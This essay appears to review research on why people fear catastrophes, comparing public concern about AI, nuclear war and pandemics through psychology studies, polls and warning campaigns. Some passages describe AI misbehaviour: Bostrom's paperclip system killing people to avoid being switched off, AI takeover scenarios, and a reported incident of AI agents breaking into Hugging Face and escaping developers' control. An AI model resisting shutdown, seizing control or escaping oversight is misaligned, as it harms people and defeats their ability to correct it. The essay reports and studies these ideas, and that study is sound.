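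Accounts of this experiment differ on what the first group read. The Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* describes a river that dried up for lack of rain, while Scientific American describes an accidental diversion. If it was a drought, the higher totals might reflect human involvement rather than intention. Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin found in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (2014) that people judged the deaths of the same number of birds to be worse when humans caused them, as in an oil spill, than when nature did. The pay-cut experiment avoids this problem because the same man caused the loss in both versions.

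*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* provides further support. Judges, lawyers and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than comparable accidental ones. The judges and lawyers rated accidental harms as less severe than the others did, but all three groups gave intentional harms about the same ratings.

Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate intended harm because they want to blame someone, and a greater harm makes a stronger case for blame. In their data, the desire to blame accounted for the whole effect of intention. Researchers had usually inferred this desire from how much blame people said someone deserved. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske tried to measure it more directly, with methods adapted from research on animals.

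All these participants judged harm that had already happened, whereas dread is about harm that may still come. Exaggerating the damage also can't do much to explain fear of extinction, since extinction already means that everyone dies, but it could matter more for smaller catastrophes. Ames and Fiske suggest that this exaggeration helps explain why governments spend so much on preventing terrorism compared with malnutrition.

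Intention may also affect how likely people think a danger is. Eugene Caruso, Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley found in *The Intentional Mind and the Hot Hand* (2010) that people were more inclined to expect a streak to continue when they saw an intention behind it. If this applies to threats, a series of hostile acts by one government should seem more likely to continue than a series of accidents.

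That expectation would often be reasonable, because an enemy, unlike an accident, can adapt to a defence. If a country screens travellers at half of its ports, someone who unknowingly carries a virus and is equally likely to arrive at any port has a 50% chance of being screened. A saboteur who carries the same virus and knows which ports have no screeners can avoid screening altogether. A person who fears the saboteur more is therefore paying attention to probability.

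### Named victims and named culprits

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that people are more generous towards a particular person in danger than towards "statistical" victims whom nobody can identify yet. A name and a photograph also tell people something about the victim, so Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested a much weaker form of identification. In one experiment, some participants lost the money they had been given, and others could share theirs with one of the losers. The givers never learned who the loser was, but they gave more if they had already drawn that person's number than if they were going to draw it after deciding how much to give.

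Other experiments gave people a victim's age, name and picture. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* reports increases of 60% in real donations and over 75% in hypothetical ones. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) offers the explanation that people choose by spontaneous feeling, and that an identified victim arouses more sympathy.

Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 study, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found no sign of the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, or about 0.3% at most. The repeat was not exact, because its donations were hypothetical, whereas the original participants gave away real money.

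Earlier results pointed the same way, though. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to 0.002. Other researchers repeated a well-known experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov with 1,835 Americans, and found that willingness to donate didn't depend on whether people saw names and pictures, or on whether one child was sick or eight. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that a Dutch review of research on giving, not yet peer-reviewed, also lists the effect among those that failed in later tests, including field experiments.

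These failures also weaken one of the better arguments that vividness matters, the apparent power of stories about individual people. Such stories may still change what people believe, but they seem to increase donations much less than researchers had thought.

A future catastrophe has no victims to name yet, so the culprit matters more to people's fear of it than the victim does. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when identification gave them no useful information. Greater anger at the identified wrongdoers accounted for the difference.

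Later results have been inconsistent. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* cites some studies in which people treated identified offenders worse and others in which they treated them better. The effect may depend on whose point of view people take. In two experiments, identification made people angrier and harsher when they took the injured person's point of view, but more forgiving when they took the wrongdoer's. Most people imagining a nuclear attack would presumably take the victims' point of view, but wanting to punish a leader for a past wrong is different from fearing what he might do next.

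### Seeing minds in machines

People readily see intentions in objects that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who were chasing, fighting or hiding from each other.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that people use their knowledge of human minds to make sense of other things because they know more about human minds than about anything else that acts. People do this more when they want to predict what something will do, and when they are lonely. Waytz and colleagues tested the part about prediction in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) and found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer behaved as if it had its own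 beliefs and desires. This suggests that an AI system will seem most like a person when it does something its users didn't expect.

However, people do not necessarily fear a machine more when it seems to have a mind. For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some used a self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a human voice, while others used one that drove the same way but had neither. People trusted Iris more than the unnamed car and blamed it less for an accident that another driver caused.

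The kind of mind may also affect how alarmed people are. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner told people about a supercomputer that could feel, one that could plan and act, or an ordinary one. People found the one that could feel unnerving, but they found the one that could plan and act not much more unnerving than the ordinary one. This counts somewhat against the idea that intention makes AI frightening, because planning is much closer to intention than feeling is. But finding a computer unnerving is a mild reaction, and participants had no reason to think the computer would hurt them.

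Chatbots answer in fluent sentences and call themselves "I", which has given people more reason to see a mind in AI. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. The metaphors generally portrayed AI as warm and competent. During the year, the researchers' measure of how human AI seemed rose by 34%, and their measure of how warm it seemed rose by 41%. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel.

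Many Americans may like a friendly chatbot and still object to building machines with minds. In a survey by Anthis and colleagues, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Nearly as many, 63%, supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, whether or not it could feel, so sentience may have added little to their objection.

Moral judgement can also change how much of a mind people see in something. Scientific American describes experiments in which people read about a nurse who either harmed a patient to make money or looked after the patient well. Readers credited the patient with more awareness when the nurse had harmed her, and the same happened when the "patient" was a robot. These experiments concern victims, but something similar could happen with culprits. People might see more intention in AI because they already think it is dangerous, in which case a correlation between fearing AI and seeing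 a mind in it would not show that seeing a mind caused the fear.

### A leader, a virus and a machine

The three dangers differ in how deliberate and how sudden they would be. AI has several entries because people can imagine an AI catastrophe in very different ways.

| Danger | Would anyone intend the harm? | How quickly would it come? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Usually, though a false alarm could start one | Minutes to days |
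| Natural pandemic | No | Weeks to months |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes after a deliberate release, no after a leak | Weeks to months |
| People attacking others with AI | Yes | Varies with the attack |
| AI system seizing control | It would act on a goal, perhaps without malice | Suddenly in most versions |
| Slow loss of control to AI | No | Years or decades |

Nuclear war ranks first in the polls, as Gilbert's theory would predict. Identifiable leaders could order a nuclear attack, and the invasion of Ukraine drew attention to one of them, Vladimir Putin. But the invasion also increased the danger, so the rise in British concern in 2022 can't show how much Putin himself contributed. A better test would be to ask people about a deliberate nuclear war and an accidental one of the same size and probability. If intention drives their fear, the accidental war should worry them less.

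Pandemics are harder for the theory to explain. They ranked above AI in all five surveys that covered the three dangers, although a natural virus, unlike the robots in films, has no intentions. Some respondents may have had an engineered virus in mind. In a Pew Research Center survey of March 2020, 23% of Americans thought someone had developed the COVID-19 virus intentionally in a laboratory, and another 6% thought it was made in one by accident. Even the 23% may not have thought that anyone released it on purpose.

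In *A Bioweapon or a Hoax?* (2020), Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty found that British and American respondents who thought people had made the coronavirus were more likely to make preparations for their own benefit, such as stockpiling. That fits the idea that an enemy makes a danger more alarming. But people who were already frightened may also have been more willing to believe in an enemy, and a survey of this kind can't show which came first.

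### A sudden takeover or a slow decline

AI stories differ in speed as well as intention. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyber-attacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. These weaken the economy, political institutions and people's trust in each other, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

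A decisive catastrophe doesn't require malice. Kasirzadeh uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them switching it off, or to use their bodies as material. Such a system would plan to kill without hatred or a wish for revenge. It is unclear whether people would react to it as they do to an enemy or to an industrial accident.

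Slow catastrophes can also be intentional. A dictator might use AI surveillance to tighten his control over thirty years, while a fault in an AI system that runs a power grid could accidentally cut off a country's electricity in a second. If people found the dictator more frightening, intention would matter more to their fear than speed.

Gilbert's theory predicts that an accumulative catastrophe would alarm people least. He compares slow change to a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone noticing. Yet people do notice many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's account. AI's harm to politics and its harm to the economy are close to people's lives even if the collapse is far away, and both were among Americans' top ten fears in Chapman's 2026 survey.

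People may worry about each harm from AI without thinking that together they could end in collapse. A poll that lists AI as a cause of extinction would then miss much of their worry. It could also undercount worry about AI because the final shock in an accumulative catastrophe could be a war or a pandemic. A respondent who imagined AI's harms ending in war might reasonably choose war from the list.

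### People with AI, or AI by itself

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. The poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, which should have raised the share more concerned about the agents.

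This result counts against the idea that most worry about AI comes from imagining a hostile robot. It is still compatible with Gilbert's claim, because people who misuse AI have intentions too, and more obviously than any machine does. Both answers name something that acts, so the question doesn't test whether people would worry less about a danger with no mind behind it. Probability could also explain the answers, since criminals already use AI for fraud, while an attack on humanity by AI agents would be new.

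Someone who worries about AI also has particular people to be angry with, such as the leaders of the companies that build it, much as someone who worries about nuclear war does. In the same poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% had not so much trust. These respondents may not think the leaders want to hurt anyone, since a person can distrust a company for being careless or greedy.

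The personification argument looks weaker still because memorable machine villains in films don't seem to have been enough to make people fear extinction by AI. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appeared in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, long before chatbots. Yet few Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2016, and Americans still named nuclear war far more often than AI in 2025. The machines in *The Terminator* destroy civilisation by starting a nuclear war, so even someone thinking of that film might have chosen nuclear weapons from the list.

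A defender of the argument could reply that people don't treat a villain as a danger until they think it could exist. British concern jumped in 2023, soon after many people first talked with a machine. But by then they also had evidence of what AI could do and had heard researchers warn about extinction, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from talking with a machine and how much from better information.

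None of these studies and polls isolates the effect of giving a threat a mind. To do that, researchers could describe the same AI catastrophe to several groups, with the same probability, speed and number of deaths. One group would read that the system wanted to destroy humanity, another that it was pursuing a harmless goal, and a third that it had malfunctioned. The researchers would also have to ask each group how likely they thought the event was and whether anyone could stop it. Readers may assume that a system that wants to kill them will keep trying, whatever probability they were told, which would give them a good reason to fear it more.

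## How AI risk is presented beside nuclear and biological risk, and how audiences respond

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, according to the nonprofit's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

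The statement calls AI risk a priority but gives no probability. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely to end humanity could still sign it, for instance because governments already put far more effort into preventing nuclear war. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is a stronger claim, which the signatories had not signed.

### What the comparison suggests

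Readers who have never thought of AI as deadly can tell from the words "pandemics and nuclear war" how large an event the signatories have in mind. The comparison also suggests a remedy, because governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty and let international inspectors check nuclear material. Hendrycks argued that the world had reduced the risk of nuclear war by cooperating and that AI needed the same level of effort.

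He used pandemics as an example of preparing too late, saying they "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". That isn't quite right, since 27% of Britons had named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction in 2016. The description fits governments better, many of which ran short of masks and tests within weeks.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. Governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons after seeing one destroy Hiroshima, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. Governments also own all the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop the most capable AI systems, so countries that signed an AI treaty would have to control those companies as well as themselves. Restricting AI might also deprive a country of medicines or software, which scrapping a warhead would not. The closest parallel to AI's benefits is nuclear energy, and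 the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had to promise countries access to it in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

Inspection would be harder too. Making enriched uranium takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can visit, while anyone who gets hold of a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. (The chips that companies use to train models are easier to track.)

Biology resembles AI more closely in these respects. A pathogen also makes copies of itself, and the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Biological weapons are therefore a closer technical match for AI than nuclear weapons, but a much less encouraging example of international control.

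### Who agrees with the statement

Most Americans agreed with the statement when pollsters showed it to them. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults a few days after the statement's release and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. The following month, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, but in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the YouGov and Harvard figures.

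The difference between 59% and 70% may be largely due to people who had no firm view. Among those who took a side in Rethink Priorities' poll, 69% agreed.

Age may help explain the Harvard result, because Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement in Rethink Priorities' poll, although most still supported it. Yet adults under 30 had been twice as likely as those over 65 to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. Perhaps younger people worried about AI but objected to a list of global priorities that left out climate change.

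Agreement with the statement seems to have had little to do with everyday worry. In the same poll, 68% said they worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, about the same as in April, before the statement came out. Rethink Priorities also warns that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared, but from a very low base.

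None of these polls shows whether the comparison itself persuaded people. To find out, a pollster would have to show half the respondents a version that called preventing extinction from AI a global priority without mentioning pandemics or nuclear war.

The statement also drew objections. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. The essay *Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial with a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to the charge that extinction is too speculative to discuss, but it doesn't settle how much attention to divert from present harms.

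Other critics questioned the signatories' motives. A commentary in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that it is easier for AI companies to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they already cause. Even if this is true, the warning could still be correct, and the companies' motives don't explain why so many academics signed.

### *The Day After*

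On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties, expecting the film to win support for their cause. Defenders of nuclear deterrence feared the same result and complained that the film would overwhelm the public.

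Overpeck concludes that the film had little effect on opinion about a freeze, though it led many people to join the debate. Support had little room to grow, since polls by 1982 showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favour. In late 1981, three-quarters of Americans had expected a nuclear war within a few years.

Researchers also ran random national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film did not transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war. They looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film's supporters had hoped to discredit.

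People's feelings changed more than their views on policy. In *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), interviewers visited households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and surveyed the same people again afterwards. The second time, nuclear war was more on people's minds. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet more of them said they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

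Many of these changes also occurred among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity, but other news may have contributed. For example, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. A survey without an unexposed group can't separate the film's effects from those of events like this.

The two studies are compatible, since one concentrated on policy views and public activity that night and the other on feelings and intentions. Someone can feel worse about nuclear war without changing her mind about missiles, and can intend to write to Congress without doing it. The studies can't show how long the effects lasted, because the telephone surveys ended that night and Schofield and Pavelchak had only one follow-up.

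The film may have mattered most to Reagan. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed", and he took a more conciliatory line towards Moscow from that autumn. But a historian interviewed for The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* thinks the film mostly reflected the mood of the time. Earlier that month, Soviet commanders had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack, which would have given Reagan a reason to reconsider even without the film.

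### Telling people about nuclear winter

A more recent experiment gave people facts about nuclear war instead of a drama. In January 2023 Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge showed 3,000 Britons and Americans fictional news reports that Russia had used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and asked how the West should respond. Half of them also saw diagrams of how a nuclear winter would affect the climate and food supply. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among Americans who saw the diagrams and 13% lower among Britons.

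These are relative differences, and fewer than one in five people supported retaliation. A 16% fall from 20% would take support to just under 17%. Ingram also measured opinion only once, so the effect may have faded within days. But the effect was on a policy choice, where *The Day After* seems to have had least influence. Most viewers of the film already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, whereas the diagrams gave people a reason to reject retaliation, since soot from a nuclear war could ruin harvests in the country that retaliated.

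### Frightening people and telling them what to do

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about smoking, cancer and road safety. Many of them expect that people will try to reduce a danger if they think they can do something about it, and that people who feel helpless will try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

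Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined about 100 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000). Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than weaker ones, though the effects were small. Frightening messages that also convinced people they could protect themselves changed behaviour the most, while those that left people feeling helpless produced the most defensiveness.

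Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled results from more than 27,000 people in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). On average, frightening messages moved people by 0.29 standard deviations, about as much as vivid messages moved attitudes. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people what they could do and 0.21 when it didn't. They found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, but fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits they must keep up.

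Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think this literature overstates how useful fear is, because many studies measure intentions and few vary both the threat and people's sense that they can act. Only six experiments that varied both and measured behaviour were left for their own analysis (2013). In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something about it. Peters and his colleagues advise campaigners to concentrate on building that belief instead of adding more fear. Six studies are a narrow basis for general advice, but the two sides agree that telling people what to do helps.

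All of this is harder to apply to extinction. A smoker can stop smoking, while a person who fears AI or nuclear war can at most vote, protest, donate or write to a politician, and can't tell whether it helped. Responses to *The Day After* don't fit the theory neatly either, because viewers felt less able to prevent a war but were more willing to try. They may have found activism worthwhile for other reasons, such as anger or the company of others, or they may have told the interviewer what they thought a concerned citizen should say.

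The 2023 statement describes a frightening outcome but suggests nothing an ordinary reader can do about it. That makes sense if it was written mainly for governments, which can act.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The editors of *Nature* worried that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is causing now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in one newspaper's style, so that what the groups read differed in topic but not in style.

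In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction seemed to think present harms would matter less, but the result was borderline and didn't recur in the larger experiment that followed. People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

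This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss concerns about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. A survey respondent can give every danger a high rating, whereas a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for facial recognition. Attention to AI's dangers may be limited even if worry about them isn't, as with COVID-19 and climate change.

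### Tests of warnings about AI

Several researchers have asked people about AI before and after showing them a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory asked participants to list the most likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI risk, and then asked again. Many who had left AI out the first time included it the second time. But the article or video may have influenced their answers by letting them guess which one interested the researchers.

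In a pilot study by Wilson, participants spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. This result is even less reliable because it depends on participants' own reports of how much their views had changed.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks. One passage warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for a change was extremely strong on society but weaker on testing, where the researchers had asked different questions before and after. Results were inconclusive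 for the question of whether people would lose control of AI, a common theme of such warnings.

In the main part of the experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI, some in ordinary language and some in language that made AI systems sound human. The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style, at least after a single reading.

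People who know little about AI risk seem to be the easiest to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then took questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

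| How much they had heard about AI risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median's rise from 50% to 70% overstates the shift. People chose from seven ranges, so a few changes near the middle could move the median by a whole range. The average rose by only six points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. People with little previous knowledge also became much more confident in their estimates after only an hour on a disputed question.

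Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Kestin and Soares asked for the second answers as soon as the event ended. The pattern across the groups is still plausible because it fits what Field found among people who work on AI. They became slightly more concerned when he gave them articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

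### Jobs, weapons and a real break-in

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want stronger rules on AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which dangers would get people to act. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about extinction did worst overall. AI risk seems to mobilise people more when it involves familiar weapons than when it involves extinction in general.

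The method only ranks messages against each other, so some of the 18 would come last even if all were persuasive. People were also predicting what would persuade them, which they may not do well. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected this concern to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak response to extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect the danger to. They accept that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. The explanation about death is particularly doubtful, since the replication project Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce a classic finding about how reminders of death affect people. The lack of personal experience is more convincing.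 Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* could draw on photographs of Hiroshima and on many people's memories of bombed cities, and that AI has nothing similar.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can partly fill this gap. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, had conservative and liberal Americans turn a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a sizable effect and that talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering.

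The firm published no scores or numbers of participants, and it had also changed other parts of the script. In the new version, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Still, many participants were horrified by the break-in, and most had never heard of it, which could explain why it had so little visible effect on national polls.

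The break-in gave listeners both a concrete picture and some evidence that AI systems can escape their developers' control, so we can't tell from the focus groups whether the picture or the evidence persuaded them. Whether or not they feared a catastrophe, people supported the six policies in the script, which included an emergency off switch and government tests of AI systems. Campaigners who only want those policies may therefore not need to frighten people.

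### The case for vivid warnings

The most direct evidence that vivid stories raise concern about AI comes from an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, wrote pairs of short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other described the problem with statistics. All the stories raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it more. The strongest story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was also the only one not based on a news report.

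Readers rated the stories about victims as more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed the extra concern to that vividness. But readers may have called a story vivid because it alarmed them, a long-standing problem of circularity in research on vividness. Ward and colleagues also measured concern, not donations, and similar stories have had little effect on donations in the larger studies.

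A climate experiment found the same gap between feeling and action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or a letter from the future, written for some as if by their own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

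Vivid warnings can be useful even if they don't immediately change what people do. People can't weigh a danger they have never considered, and a probability alone means little to most readers. Ward and colleagues stop short of saying that more concern would be good, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power. One reader replied that concern is a poor goal unless people also understand something true.

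### Detailed scenarios

Communicators face this choice most sharply when they describe a whole catastrophe. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how American and Chinese developers might race towards superintelligence. It has two endings. In one, the companies slow down and people keep control. In the other, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, which are a more familiar danger than AI itself.

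The detail holds readers' attention. It also gives critics something to check, which a vague warning that AI might end badly would not. After publication, for instance, critics disputed the statistical model behind the dates.

But a detailed story can also seem more likely than it is, which is another case of the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance. The chance of catastrophe could be higher, since other routes could also lead there. Readers can therefore go wrong by treating one story as a forecast, or by rejecting the whole danger because one step looks weak.

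The title *AI 2027* could similarly make people trust the next warning less if they take it as a prediction and the year passes without incident. When *AI 2027* was written, 2027 was the single most likely year in its forecasts, but the median estimates were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect it to pass without incident.

Trippenbach and colleagues have almost the opposite worry. They think most people dismiss *AI 2027* as unrealistic because they have no feel for exponential growth. The earlier experiments support both possibilities, since a plausible cause made events seem more likely, while symptoms that were hard to imagine made a disease seem less likely. Researchers could test which effect matters more by giving some people the full scenario and others a one-page summary, then asking both groups to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

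A scenario can also change beliefs its writer wasn't thinking about. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some people read that their security advisers recommended an immediate military strike to stop a threat from AI, and 38% of them authorised it. Those who read the scenario put the chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% among people who hadn't read it. The statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Perhaps the scenario made readers think that fear would push governments into a deal.

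Some specialists object to what vivid stories leave out. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar says that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies. Slow damage to politics or the economy is much harder to turn into a plot.

### Giving a number with the picture

A communicator can describe a catastrophe in concrete terms and still say how likely it is, as the British government does in its National Risk Register. The 2023 edition describes a severe respiratory pandemic in which about half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. The government estimates the chance of such an event within five years at between 5% and 25%. The same edition gives no such scenario or probability for AI, which it treats as a long-term problem.

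Forecasters disagree too widely about AI for a single number to summarize their views, but a picture can show both the risk and the disagreement. One such picture is a bag of 1,000 balls in which each black ball stands for human extinction by 2100. Based on the 2022 tournament's medians, superforecasters would put in about four black balls for AI, and AI experts would put in 30. For nuclear war, superforecasters would put in fewer than one, and nuclear experts five or six. Using the same bag for both dangers makes them easier to compare than a mixture of percentages and odds would.

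A probability quoted with a story should be for the event the story describes. A writer who describes extinction and then quotes the 12% that AI experts gave for a catastrophe would make extinction seem four times as likely as those experts thought. A scenario like *AI 2027* needs two probabilities, one for the particular story and one for the broader outcome. Adding a story in which people avoid the disaster may also help, since imagining the opposite outcome can counter the first story's influence. None of the experiments on AI messages has tested these methods, and most measured concern without checking whether people's estimates had become more accurate.
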